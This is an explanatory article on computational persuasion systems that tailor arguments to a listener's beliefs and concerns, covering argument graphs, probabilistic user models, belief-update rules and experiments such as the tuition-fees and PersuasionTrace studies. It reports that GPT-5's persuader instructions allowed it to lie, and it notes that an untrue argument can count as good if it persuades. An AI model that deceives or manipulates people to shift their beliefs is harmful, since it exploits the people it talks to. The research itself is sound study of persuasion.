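# Computational persuasion that tailors arguments to a listener's beliefs, emotions and prior knowledge

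## What a system that tailors its arguments is made of

Computational persuasion is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with software that tries to change what a person believes or does by arguing with them. Hunter (2016), in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, calls such software an automated persuasion system. The person it argues with is called the listener here and the "persuadee" in many papers. Researchers have mostly considered applications to health and habits, such as eating less, drinking less, taking a vaccine, finishing a course of antibiotics or saving money, but a shop or a political campaign could use the same technology.

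A system that tailors its arguments chooses them, or their wording, according to who the listener is or what the listener has said. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives an example that shows why this might matter. A health adviser wants a student to join a stop-smoking programme, but the student is reluctant and does not explain why. From experience, the adviser suspects a worry about weight, but has to guess whether the student fears losing weight by becoming anxious about their studies and eating less, or gaining it by snacking while they study. If the fear is of losing weight, the adviser can mention the programme's free yoga classes, which help with stress. Yoga does little for a student who is afraid of gaining weight and would rather hear about a healthy eating course, which is the reply in Hunter's version of the example.

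### Arguments and argument graphs

An argument consists of reasons, called premises, and a claim they are meant to support. A worried smoker might conclude from the premise "My appetite will increase" that "I will put on too much weight", which is the claim. In ordinary talk, people often leave the premise or the claim unsaid, which makes the argument an enthymeme. In formal work, an argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where α is the claim and Φ is a consistent set of statements that entails α and contains no unnecessary statements.

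A counterargument attacks another argument, either rebutting it by denying its claim or undercutting it by denying a premise. Hunter's lecture slides *Computational Persuasion* (2016) include an exchange with both. Paul says that a car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga answers that the car is not safe because there have been explosions, which rebuts Paul's claim. Paul replies that the news about explosions is unreliable, which undercuts Olga's argument.

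An argument graph is a diagram of such attacks. Each node is an argument and each arrow runs from an attacker to its target. In symbols it is a pair (N, R), where N is the set of arguments and R is the set of ordered pairs (X, Y) such that X attacks Y. Three arguments from the smoking example are enough to make one:

- A: Giving up smoking will be good for your health.
- B: My appetite will increase, so I will put on too much weight.
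- C: You can join a healthy eating course, which will keep your weight down.

A is the persuasion goal, the claim that the system is meant to get the listener to accept by the end of the conversation. B attacks A, and C defends A by attacking B. Hunter's own graph has a second branch, in which the yoga class answers the fear of losing weight. In both branches, the listener's objection is one arrow from the goal and the system's reply is two arrows away. Longer exchanges of this kind continue the pattern, with the listener's arguments at odd distances from the goal and the system's at even ones.

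Some researchers add arrows for support as well as attack. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) includes support arrows because one argument can give further reasons for another.

### The three parts and one turn through them

Hadoux and colleagues build their system from a domain model, a user model and a dialogue engine.

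The domain model is the stock of arguments, arranged as a graph. It has to contain the objections that listeners are likely to raise as well as the system's own points. For a study of university tuition fees in the United Kingdom, Hadoux and colleagues wrote 146 short arguments using material from newspapers and online forums. They arranged them into two overlapping graphs, one for keeping the £9,000 fee and one for abolishing it, and the system used whichever graph opposed the participant's opinion. Many arguments appear in both graphs with their roles reversed. Arguments in a domain model can also carry labels. In the scheme of Chalaguine and colleagues, a label shows that an argument concerns, for instance, a cost, a risk or an obstacle, and a "myth" label flags common falsehoods so that the system makes sure to argue against them.

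The user model is the system's set of estimates about the listener, any of which may be wrong. In the fees study, it covered how strongly the listener believed each argument, as a number from 0 to 1, and which concerns mattered most to them. A concern is something the listener cares about that an argument can raise or address, such as student debt or fairness.

Concerns are kept apart from beliefs because a record of beliefs alone could not separate two listeners who believe the same things but care about different ones. Hadoux and colleagues give the example of a volunteer raising money for a hospital charity on a street near a university. The volunteer stops a passer-by who looks like a professor, and will probably get one chance to make a case. Donations to the hospital pay for cancer research and for hearing equipment for deaf people, and the professor would believe either statement.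 The volunteer leads with the cancer research because research is close to a professor's own interests. If the next passer-by has the same beliefs about the hospital but has a deaf child, the better argument is probably the hearing equipment. In the example of the reluctant student, a record of concerns alone would not be enough, because both possible students care about their weight but differ in what they believe will happen to it.

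The dialogue engine runs the conversation. It contains a protocol, which defines the moves each side may make, and a strategy, which chooses the system's move from those permitted.

Suppose the student is talking to software of this kind instead of an adviser. The system opens with the persuasion goal. The engine finds the arguments that attack this goal in the domain model and displays them as a menu. The student can also agree and raise nothing, or disagree for a reason that is not listed. The student ticks the worry about gaining weight. The engine then collects from the domain model the arguments that attack this worry and have not yet come up. The strategy uses the user model to check whether the student is likely to believe each argument and whether it touches on anything they care about. The engine displays the chosen argument, updates the user model, and opens a new menu of objections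 the student might raise to the reply.

The strategy makes no difference in a graph with only one reply to each worry. In the fees graphs, which have more than a hundred arguments each, an objection can have several replies. Listeners could also tick several objections at once. The protocol required the system to answer all the objections from the listener's first menu but let it skip some after that, because answering every objection can tire the listener.

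Menus remove the need to interpret free text, but the system cannot answer an objection that its designers did not foresee. A better user model does not solve this, because the system can only choose among the arguments it has. In about 15% of conversations with the tailoring version of the fees system, the listener at some point chose the option to disagree for an unlisted reason.

A menu also helps only if the student is willing to tick the true worry. In an earlier design, which Hunter considered in *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, only the system argues, and it replies to objections it supposes the listener holds. The system is in much the same position as the adviser with the silent student, and it relies mostly on the user model.

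### Profiles and conversations

The volunteer guessed about the professor from what was visible before anyone spoke. This is profile-based tailoring, which uses information the persuader has before the conversation, such as the listener's age, politics or personality. In Hunter's example, a persuader trying to get people to vote should tell someone who tends to follow the crowd that most people voted last time, and tell someone who is strict about rules that voting is a duty. Hunter adds that getting the personality wrong can do harm.

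In-conversation adaptation uses what the listener says or shows during the dialogue. Chalaguine and colleagues illustrate it with a short dialogue about exercise that requires no profile of the listener. The system suggests an exercise class. The listener objects that classes are boring, so the system proposes indoor climbing. When the listener says that this is too expensive, the system asks, "Do you work?" The listener answers "No", and the system mentions that the local sports centre offers a free climbing course to people registered as unemployed. The listener agrees to try it.

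The fees system combined the two. Before the conversation, each participant took a ten-item personality test and gave their age, their sex, whether they were a student and how many children they had. Hadoux and colleagues had trained decision trees on 110 other people's answers to such questions to predict how likely a person with a given profile is to rank one concern above another. That part of the user model stayed fixed during the conversation, while the participant's menu choices determined which replies were available.

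The reason for using a profile was partly practical. Each extra question makes the listener more likely to give up, so a system that learns everything by asking may lose the person before it reaches its best argument. A profile takes up no turns in the dialogue, but it treats the listener as a typical member of a group. It may also draw on data collected for another purpose; Hadoux and colleagues mention medical records as a possible source.

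### Where the field came from

In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguished persuasion through the argument itself, the speaker's character and the audience's emotions. He also described how the young, the old and the rich tend to think and feel, so that a speaker could fit a speech to them.

The formal side is much younger. In the 1970s Charles Hamblin and then Jim Mackenzie described dialogue as a game with a list of moves and rules for when a player may make them. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung introduced the argument graph and a method for working out which of its arguments are acceptable. Trevor Bench-Capon reintroduced the audience in 2003 by attaching a value to each argument. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

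Meanwhile, designers of "persuasive technology" were building diaries, reminders and games to help people change their habits. Hunter noticed that these tools contained almost no arguments. Their designers left the case for changing implicit, or assumed that the person had already accepted it. From about 2015, Hunter's group at University College London set out to build systems that argue and keep a model of the listener. In 2016 Hunter still judged rich conversation in natural language to be out of reach in the short term, so the group's systems used menus. Language models, which can read and write free text, have since removed that obstacle.

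### Predicting what a listener will accept

Much of the formal work before Hunter's programme was about which arguments win. In Dung's method, a set of arguments can stand together if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is attacked back by some member. In the three-argument graph, nothing attacks C, so C stands. C defeats B, so A stands too, and the result is the set {A, C}. By this test, the system has won as soon as it mentions the healthy eating course.

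The student may disagree, perhaps because they doubt that the course works or don't intend to attend it. Ignoring an attack can also be reasonable. In an example from Hunter's slides, one friend says that John won't enjoy a picnic in a hay field because he has hay fever. Another replies that John has taken a homeopathic remedy and will be fine. Dung's method accepts the reply and rejects the first argument, because nothing in the graph attacks the reply. But someone who thinks that homeopathic remedies are just water will reasonably go on believing the first friend.

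Experiments with people support this. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2015), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, gave 142 people six short scenarios and asked which of four arguments they would use next. In one scenario, a couple is deciding whether to buy an SUV, and one spouse has said it is too expensive. The most popular answer, chosen by 37%, was that banks offer good car loans. Under the formal theory, this was the only weak argument of the four, because another option, that interest rates will be high, attacks it. Across all six scenarios, people chose an argument that is justified under the theory 67.3% of the time. In transcripts of real telephone conversations about capital punishment and trial by jury, the figure was below 45%, about what picking arguments at random would give.

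I would not rest the whole case on this.

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, point out that the researchers drew the graphs themselves, and the participants may have seen different connections between the arguments. Choosing what to say also differs from accepting what someone else says.

Polberg and Hunter therefore asked people directly. They showed participants two invented dialogues about flu vaccines, and after each step asked how far they agreed with every statement and how the statements related to one another. Participants often saw connections between statements that the designers had not intended. They judged statements using their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose, and a correct fact that was new to them often did not change their opinion. The study was small and exploratory, with 40 responses to each dialogue.

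The fees study offers a more direct test, because it compared the formal result of each argument with the listener's own verdict. In most of its conversations, the system answered every objection the listener raised, so it would win under Dung's method. Yet more than a third of the listeners in those conversations ended further from the persuasion goal than they started. This was true for both the tailoring version and a version that picked its replies at random.

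For this reason, Hadoux and colleagues use the argument graph to map what the two sides can say, and predict the outcome by forecasting what this listener will believe. At the end they ask the listener directly. Hunter writes that "Persuasion is not normative", meaning that an inconsistent or untrue argument counts as good if it persuades, although Hunter warns that it may backfire with some audiences and raises moral and regulatory problems. A strategy that only maximises predicted acceptance does not by itself favour true arguments. Any preference for them has to come from the people who fill the domain model, or from limits they place on the strategy.

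## How a system represents what a listener believes

To forecast what a listener will accept, a system has to start from what they already believe. The fees system records this using the epistemic approach to probabilistic argumentation, which keeps the argument graph fixed and gives each argument a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the listener believes it. In *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, Hunter and Thimm (2014) treat the number as the listener's degree of belief that the argument is justifiable, that is, that its premises hold and its claim follows from them. Above 0.5 the listener believes the argument to some degree, below 0.5 they disbelieve it, and at exactly 0.5 they do neither. Hunter and Thimm call the set of arguments above 0.5 an epistemic extension. It replaces the winning set in Dung's method, but it describes one person's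 opinion.

### Beliefs as probabilities

Behind these numbers is a probability distribution over sets of arguments. Take two arguments from the smoking example: the persuasion goal A (giving up will be good for your health) and the objection B (I will put on too much weight). The listener might accept A alone, B alone, both or neither. The system divides a total probability of 1 among these four sets, and the belief in A is the sum over every set that contains A:

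P(A) = Σ P(X), for all sets X with A ∈ X

Here are invented numbers for two students.

| Arguments the student accepts | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Belief in A** | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| **Belief in B** | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

The belief in A, written P(A), differs from the probability that the student accepts only A, written P({A}). For the first student, P(A) is 0.6 and P({A}) is 0.5.

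The two students believe each argument to the same degree, but they call for different replies. Suppose the system learns that each student worries about weight. Only the rows containing B remain possible, so the probability of A becomes 0.1/0.3, or one third, for the first student and 1 for the second. The first student's worry counts against the goal. The second student accepts the goal despite the worry, so a reply about healthy eating would waste a turn.

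The table doubles in size with every argument added. Three arguments give 8 sets, twenty give over a million, and the 106 arguments in the smaller of the two fees graphs give about 8 × 10³¹, too many for any survey to cover. The fees system therefore keeps a separate estimate for each argument, so it cannot tell the two students apart. It connects arguments using the graph's arrows and a rule for updating beliefs along them.

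A full table is still practical for a handful of statements. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses one for two beliefs and a target claim, which have eight true-or-false combinations. The researchers fill in the table by prompting a language model to answer as one randomly selected adult American. This is far cheaper than a survey, but someone would have to check the model's answers against those of real Americans.

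People's beliefs may also break the laws of probability, as *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) acknowledges. A system that records a separate number for each belief can't detect this, because any list of such numbers fits some probability distribution. It would detect a violation only if it asked about combinations and a listener rated "A and B" higher than A.

So far, the belief values do not have to be consistent with the attacks between arguments. Polberg and Hunter set out more than twenty optional rules, called postulates, that can constrain them. Under the "rational" postulate, a listener who believes an attacker does not believe its target. Under the stricter "coherent" postulate, if B attacks A, then P(A) can be at most 1 − P(B), so a student who believes the weight objection at 0.7 can believe the goal at no more than 0.3. The "trusting" postulate requires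 a listener to believe any argument whose attackers they all disbelieve. Nothing attacks the healthy eating course, so the student who doubts that it works violates this postulate.

Four of the postulates together reproduce one of Dung's standard tests. A modeller can drop one of the four to describe a listener who departs from Dung's method in one respect.

### Uncertainty about the belief itself

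An estimate of 0.6 might rest on what the listener has just said or on a guess about people in general. To record the difference, Hadoux and colleagues replace the single number with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is highest where the belief is most likely to be. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape:

f(x) = x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The mean is α/(α + β). With both parameters at 1 the curve is flat, which suits a system that has no information about the belief. Large values give a narrow peak, and values below 1 concentrate the probability near 0 and 1.

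Suppose six people report their belief in an argument as 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The method of moments picks the beta distribution that has the same mean and variance as the data:

1. The mean μ is 3.7/6, or about 0.617.
2. The variance ν, the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.0047.
3. The common factor μ(1 − μ)/ν − 1 is about 49.
4. Multiplying this factor by μ gives α ≈ 30, and multiplying it by 1 − μ gives β ≈ 19.

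The method requires ν to be smaller than μ(1 − μ), which is 0.236 here. About 95% of the area under the resulting curve lies above 0.5, so the system would predict that a seventh person believes the argument.

That is more certainty than six reports justify, because the calculation treats their spread as the whole population's. Dividing by five instead of six when computing the variance, the usual correction for a small sample, lowers α to about 25 and β to about 16.

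The curve can also be wide either because people disagree with one another or because each person is unsure. In a conversation, asking the listener would settle the first kind of uncertainty but might do little about the second. A survey that collects one number per person cannot separate the two, but people can report their own uncertainty. In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), participants moved two sliders, each tied to a question, until a beta curve on the screen matched what they thought. In one illustration, the mean goes from 56 to 51 after new information while the standard deviation falls from 18.47 to 7.44, which means the belief has become much firmer but has hardly moved.

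### Beliefs collected from a crowd

For the fees system, Hadoux and colleagues estimated beliefs in 146 arguments. They split the arguments into 13 groups and recruited 80 people online to rate each group. This gave them 11,680 ratings, excluding those from people who failed attention checks. Raters used a slider from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) that recorded hundredths of a point. A rating of −2.89 corresponds to a belief of about 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale.

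Raters were instructed to give a single judgement of the whole argument. Given "X therefore Y", they considered whether they agreed with X, whether they agreed with Y and whether X justified Y. A low rating does not show which part the rater rejected, even though someone who doubts a premise needs a different reply from someone who thinks the conclusion doesn't follow.

The researchers wanted people to judge each argument by itself, so they never put an argument and an objection to it in the same group. This was sensible for measuring separate beliefs, but it meant that nobody rated them together, so the data could not distinguish the two students in the table.

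Some arguments divided the raters in a way that no single peak could describe. One was that university education is an investment in the whole country's economy, so everyone should contribute to it. Here the ratings clustered in the middle and at both extremes. Hadoux and colleagues fitted a mixture, which is a weighted sum of several beta distributions:

P(x) = 0.15 × Beta(x; 0.12, 0.45) + 0.85 × Beta(x; 3.41, 3.38)

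The first component has both parameters below 1, so its probability lies mostly near 0, with a smaller concentration near 1. It represents people with strong views, most of whom reject the argument. The second component, with 85% of the weight, is a broad hump centred on 0.5. The mean of the whole mixture is about 0.46, which, taken alone, would suggest a mildly sceptical public and miss the firm opponents. The researchers chose the number of components with a fitting algorithm that balances fit to the data against the complexity of the curve.

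A mixture shows that subgroups exist but not who belongs to them. Hadoux and colleagues suggest using existing data to match a new listener to a subgroup. The fees system, however, used its profile questions to predict concerns and drew starting beliefs from the crowd's curves. The raters presumably included people on both sides of the fees question, whereas each listener had just said which side they were on. The beliefs in the user model were therefore much less personal than the concerns.

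### What the listener has heard of

Someone can fail to accept an argument because they reject it or have never come across it. A low belief score does not distinguish these cases, but the constellation approach does. It assigns a probability to each smaller version of the argument graph that the listener might have in mind, with some arguments or attacks missing.

Polberg and Hunter work through a graph with one attack. Let the attacker be the healthy eating course and the target be the worry about weight. Their numbers then read as follows:

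- 0.81 that the student knows both arguments but sees no conflict between them.
- 0.09 that the student knows both and sees that the course answers the worry.
- 0.09 that the student has only the worry in mind.
- 0.01 that the student has only the course in mind.

The system applies Dung's test to each small graph and, for each argument, adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which it passes. The worry passes in the first and third cases, so the student accepts it with probability 0.90. The course passes in every case except the third, so its probability is 0.91. Given these numbers, the student almost certainly knows that the course exists, so the system should explain how it would keep the student's weight down. The approach allows for people who see different graphs, but its weakness is that it assumes they all apply Dung's test to the graph they see.

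In 2013 Tjitze Rienstra, Matthias Thimm and Nir Oren described nested models of awareness, which contain what the system thinks the listener knows, what it thinks the listener thinks the system knows, and so on. A student who expects the system to have a ready answer to a worry about weight might not mention it, and only a model with the second layer could predict this. The models can also include "virtual" arguments, which the system cannot name but presumes the listener has. Each extra layer is harder to check, because the listener's moves are only indirect evidence of what they think the system knows.

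Chalaguine and colleagues mention that a system can also model uncertainty about the moves a listener has made before. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) presents Persona, a framework for software that explains itself. Persona keeps several candidate models of the person and adjusts their probabilities as the dialogue goes on.

### Graphs with support and personal rules

The approaches so far describe how arguments conflict. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2018) also represents support. Its graphs label each arrow with a plus for support, a minus for attack or a star for an influence that is neither, and add written constraints on how beliefs affect one another.

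Their example of a star is Mark, who is waiting for his exam results and can apply to at most two universities. If his belief that he will get good grades is 0.2 or less, he applies only to his fourth choice. Between 0.2 and 0.5 he applies to his third and fourth choices, between 0.5 and 0.8 to his second and third, and from 0.8 upwards to his first and second. The first of these constraints reads:

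p(grades) ≤ 0.2 → p(first) < 0.5 ∧ p(second) < 0.5 ∧ p(third) < 0.5 ∧ p(fourth) > 0.5

As Mark grows more confident, the third choice goes from disbelieved to believed and back to disbelieved, so neither a plus nor a minus would describe the relationship.

Arrows and constraints can both differ between people. For example, two train passengers, Jack and Jill, have the same arguments but connect them differently. Both see a live travel app predict that they will arrive on time. Jack has found the app unreliable and ignores the prediction, while Jill has found it reliable and takes the prediction as a reason to believe they will be on time.

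A system can also use constraints between beliefs to infer beliefs it has not asked about. If believing C leads a listener to believe B, and believing B rules out believing A, then a listener who says they believe C does not believe A. When beliefs can take only a few values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, this reasoning is equivalent to ordinary propositional logic, and standard constraint-solving software can do it. Five levels would be enough for many questionnaires.

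The constraints are hard to obtain, and Hunter and colleagues left that problem to later work. *A Filtering-based General Approach to Learning Rational Constraints of Epistemic Graphs* (2022) argues that constraints learned from crowd data alone can be irrational because the learning ignores the graph, and proposes using both. Computing time also rises sharply as the variety of constraints grows. For persuasion, I would be wary of filtering too strictly, because a constraint that looks irrational may accurately describe the listener. Hunter and colleagues designed these graphs partly to represent people who reason badly.

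### Testing the formal rules on people

Experiments give some idea of how far listeners follow the formal theory. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai. Participants read an argument alone, then with an attacker, then with a defender that attacked the attacker. One set went like this:

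- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: The battery has just been changed today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so the battery has not been changed.

Across six such sets of arguments, people's average confidence in A's conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.9 to 4.0 after B attacked A, then rose to 5.2 after C attacked B. Dung's method correctly predicts the fall and the rise, but it treats A as fully restored once C has defeated B, whereas people regained only about two thirds of the confidence they had lost.

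Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants had been setting aside their own objections for the sake of the exercise, and that an objection from the experimenter brought these to mind. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. They first repeated the experiment with 103 usable participants and again found an incomplete recovery, with an average of 5.61 at the start and 5.21 at the end. Then they showed other participants all three arguments at once, so that no objection came as a surprise. The average was 5.12, no higher than before, which counts against the explanation.

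The original data allow a simpler explanation. Rahwan and colleagues had a separate group rate the attackers, and the defenders lowered confidence in the attackers only from 5.1 to 4.1, roughly the midpoint of the scale. If people still half believe B, they have a reason not to return fully to A. A model with degrees of belief can represent this, whereas Dung's method has to count B as defeated.

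Participants may also have had a different graph in mind. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that A's premise, that the battery is not working, contradicts B's conclusion that it is working. A reader could therefore think that A and B attack each other, and that B and C do too. If so, Dung's method no longer requires anyone to accept A.

How people judge an argument also depends on its subject. Hunter and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants judged two stories differently even though they had the same formal structure. In one, a newspaper cast doubt on the more accurate of two weather forecasters. In the other, a friend revealed that a trusted mechanic had made unnecessary repairs. Participants probably drew on different background knowledge for each story.

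The flu-vaccine study by Polberg and Hunter dealt with some of these problems by letting participants say which connections they saw between arguments. Participants used more levels of agreement than Dung's accepted, rejected and undecided, and they saw some arguments as supporting others, which his method does not capture. Individual postulates often described their answers well even where the standard tests failed. These results favour graded beliefs for a user model, though a flexible set of rules will fit more people than a strict one.

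Because the recovery is incomplete, Rahwan and colleagues advise artificial agents not to bring up an objection the listener has not raised, even if they can answer it. The menus in the fees system instead show every listener a list of objections to choose from. The losses in the two experiments were 0.7 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, mostly with neutral puzzles about things like car batteries. Nobody has measured whether the menus cause a similar loss.

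## How beliefs change during a conversation

A user model starts with estimates of the listener's beliefs. To compare possible replies, a system must also predict how each would change those beliefs. Hadoux and colleagues use three values for each argument. The initial belief is the starting estimate. The attacked belief is lower if the listener believes an objection to the argument. The reinstated belief is higher than the attacked belief if a reply defeats the objection.

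### Attack and recovery

The initial belief, init(A), is a random draw from the beta distribution for argument A. The effect of an attack depends on a coefficient, which is near 0 when the listener strongly believes the attackers and near 1 when they don't:

k_init(A) = (1 − init(B₁)) × (1 − init(B₂)) × …

Here B₁, B₂ and so on are the arguments that have attacked A in the dialogue. With no attackers, the coefficient is 1. A second coefficient, k_reinst(A), has the same form but uses the attackers' reinstated beliefs. The rule is then:

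- att(A) = init(A) × k_init(A) if the initial belief in at least one attacker is above 0.5. Otherwise att(A) = init(A).
- reinst(A) = att(A) + k_reinst(A) × (1 − att(A)) if A has attackers and the reinstated belief in each of them is 0.5 or less. Otherwise reinst(A) = att(A).

Here is the rule applied to the three smoking arguments.

| | A: giving up is good for you | B: I will put on weight | C: healthy eating course |
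|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Attacked** | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.7 |
| **Reinstated** | 0.32 + 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.7 |

The objection lowers belief in the goal from 0.8 to 0.32. The reply then cuts belief in the objection to 0.18, and belief in the goal rises to 0.88, above its starting value. Hadoux and colleagues did not intend this. They assume that an argument regains only part of the belief it lost, as in the experiments in Dubai. Their worked example has the same three starting values but ends at 0.71, because it lets belief in the objection recover to 0.426 while the listener still believes the reply, which the formula rules out.

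The overshoot happens because the formula moves belief towards 1 rather than its initial value. A student who starts at 0.3 would end at 0.84 after one objection and one reply. Replacing the 1 with init(A) would prevent this, and in the example it also happens to give 0.71. But belief in the goal could then never end above its starting point, so the system would predict that it cannot win over anyone who raises an objection.

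The better version depends on what the initial belief already includes. If the student starts at 0.3 because they worry about their weight, a good reply should raise their belief above 0.3. If they had not thought about weight until they saw it on the menu, a return to 0.3 is about the most we would expect. The rule is the same for both students, so it subtracts the first student's worry twice.

The coefficients are also meant to make an argument's influence fade with its distance from the goal. Small changes do fade. Raising the initial belief in the reply from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the final belief in the goal. But the cut-off at 0.5 can prevent this. Suppose the student answers, with a belief of 0.6, that they have no time for a course. Belief in the reply drops to 0.28, the worry about weight recovers to 0.77, and the goal falls back to 0.32, the value it would have if nobody had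 mentioned the course.

Other methods calculate an argument's strength from its attackers. Hadoux and colleagues rejected them partly because those methods rate an unattacked argument as stronger than an attacked one, whereas a listener may disbelieve an argument that nobody has attacked. Their own rule remains largely untested as a description of how people's beliefs change. The fees study measured belief in the goal only before and after the conversation, so it could not show whether listeners moved through these stages.

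### Revising the model of the other party

The rule predicts the listener's reaction but doesn't correct the model when the prediction is wrong. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, studied when such corrections help. Their persuader keeps a list of possibilities for what the listener knows. It states one fact at a time, and after each one the listener says honestly whether they are convinced.

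They compare three persuaders that state the same facts in the same order:

- The "exhaustive" persuader ignores its candidates and continues until it succeeds or has nothing left to say.
- The "basic" persuader adds each fact it states to every candidate, and gives up when no candidate leaves a way to succeed.
- The "smart" persuader does the same, but also deletes any candidate under which the listener should already be convinced and isn't.

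If the truth about the listener is on the initial list, all three persuaders succeed in the same cases, though the smart one may recognise sooner when persuasion will fail. If the truth is missing from the list, the smart persuader can fail where the other two succeed, and the reverse never happens.

One of their proofs shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the persuader has five facts, numbered 1 to 5, and the listener knows facts 1 and 2. The persuader considers three possibilities: the listener knows facts 2 and 5, facts 2 and 4, or only fact 3. It states fact 1, which the listener already knew, and the listener remains unconvinced. Fact 1 would have convinced a listener who fit either of the first two possibilities, so the smart persuader deletes both. Nothing it could add would convince a listener who knew only fact 3, so it gives up, even though fact 5, the next on its list, would have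 persuaded the actual listener.

The proofs assume that the listener believes everything they are told and never hides their opinion. Someone who says "fair enough" to end a conversation would mislead all three persuaders. The exhaustive persuader also looks better here than it would in practice, because the model doesn't penalize long conversations. The smart method would be safer if it made unlikely candidates less probable instead of deleting them, and reserved some probability for a listener who fits none of them. Black and Hunter left probabilities to future work.

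### A listener built from a Bayesian network

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, presents PersuasionTrace, a platform that records what people believe after each message in a conversation. The researchers also used it to test a simulated listener whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow has probabilities for how one belief affects another.

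For each of 27 claims, a language model proposed a network of four related beliefs and the arrows between them. For the claim that students should have to wear school uniforms, two of the related beliefs are that uniforms hide differences in wealth and that clothing is a basic part of self-expression. After the researchers removed beliefs with no path to the claim, the networks averaged 3.45 related beliefs.

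Each simulated listener starts with a level of agreement and is susceptible to one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. When a message arrives, the simulation goes through four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five small claims.
2. It scores each small claim for how strongly it supports the persuader's goal, which beliefs it concerns, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
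3. A formula treats each small claim as evidence and adjusts the probabilities in the network.
4. A language model receives the new beliefs and the conversation so far, and writes the listener's reply.

The third step works as follows for a small claim that favours the goal. Let p be its support score, r its relevance to a belief, and φ the force of its rhetoric for this listener. The formula multiplies the odds of the belief by

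1 + (φ/3) × r × 2(p − 0.5)

For a small claim that goes against the goal, the formula divides instead of multiplying and uses the absolute value of the last term. Suppose the persuader says that uniforms hide differences in wealth, with p = 0.9, r = 0.9 and φ = 1. The multiplier is 1.24, so a listener who was at 0.50 on this belief moves to about 0.55. If the network gives a 66% chance of supporting uniforms to someone who holds the belief and 34% to someone who doesn't, support for uniforms rises only from 0.50 to about 0.52, because the premise is loosely connected to the conclusion.

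Language models do the reading and writing, but the formula determines how far beliefs move. The researchers compared this approach with a plain language model told to play the listener and report the listener's belief. They also tested a language model that was given the related beliefs but no formula for updating them.

### How people's beliefs moved

The human data come from 255 conversations, most of them between GPT-5 and American participants recruited online. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the persuader's messages and at the end. GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial position.

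Moore and colleagues sorted 84 of these conversations into two clusters. In one, 44 people barely moved, with an average final shift towards the persuader of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 shifted by 0.437 on average, moving a long way early on and then drifting partly back. A system that measured belief only in the middle of such a conversation would overestimate its own success.

The researchers set the clustering method to produce two groups, so this split does not establish that there are two types of listener. They also note that the groups differ mostly in total movement. All 84 people discussed the same claim, that social media are making people stupid. Repeated questions may also have encouraged people to keep their answers steady.

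The researchers also had a language model rate each persuader's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to the persuader's credibility. Persuaders who appealed more to their credibility tended to persuade less, both in a separate group of 32 conversations (p = 0.048) and in 750 debates from an earlier study (p = 0.031). Neither dataset showed a clear effect of logic or emotion. Among the 84 clustered conversations, however, appeals to credibility made no clear difference, and people who had heard more appeals to emotion were more likely to be in the group that moved.

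These results do not show that appeals to authority cause listeners to resist. GPT-5 chose its own style of argument, so it may have appealed to authority when a listener was already resisting. Its instructions also allowed it to lie, and some listeners may have doubted its credentials. Randomly assigning the style of argument would separate these explanations.

Evidence from arguments between people is more favourable to appeals to credibility. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) analysed ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each successful reply was paired with an unsuccessful one, so the average success rate was 50%. Replies that relied only on credibility succeeded 31% of the time, but there were only about a dozen. Replies that used logic or emotion succeeded more often when they also used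 credibility, and those that used all three succeeded 57% of the time. Chen and colleagues also counted references to outside authorities as credibility, while PersuasionTrace generally counted only claims about the speaker. These results are too mixed to justify a general rule against citing expertise in a system that tailors its arguments.

### Testing the simulated listeners

Moore and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.4, to read conversations and score how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian-network listener scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and the plain language-model listener 64.7. A version of the language-model listener that was shown the related beliefs did no better, scoring 64.2.

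These scores reflect how GPT-5.4 represents a human listener, which may not match how people behave. The samples were small, with 50 conversations for each kind of listener, and the description of the human sample is inconsistent because its 50 conversations supposedly came from a group of only 32.

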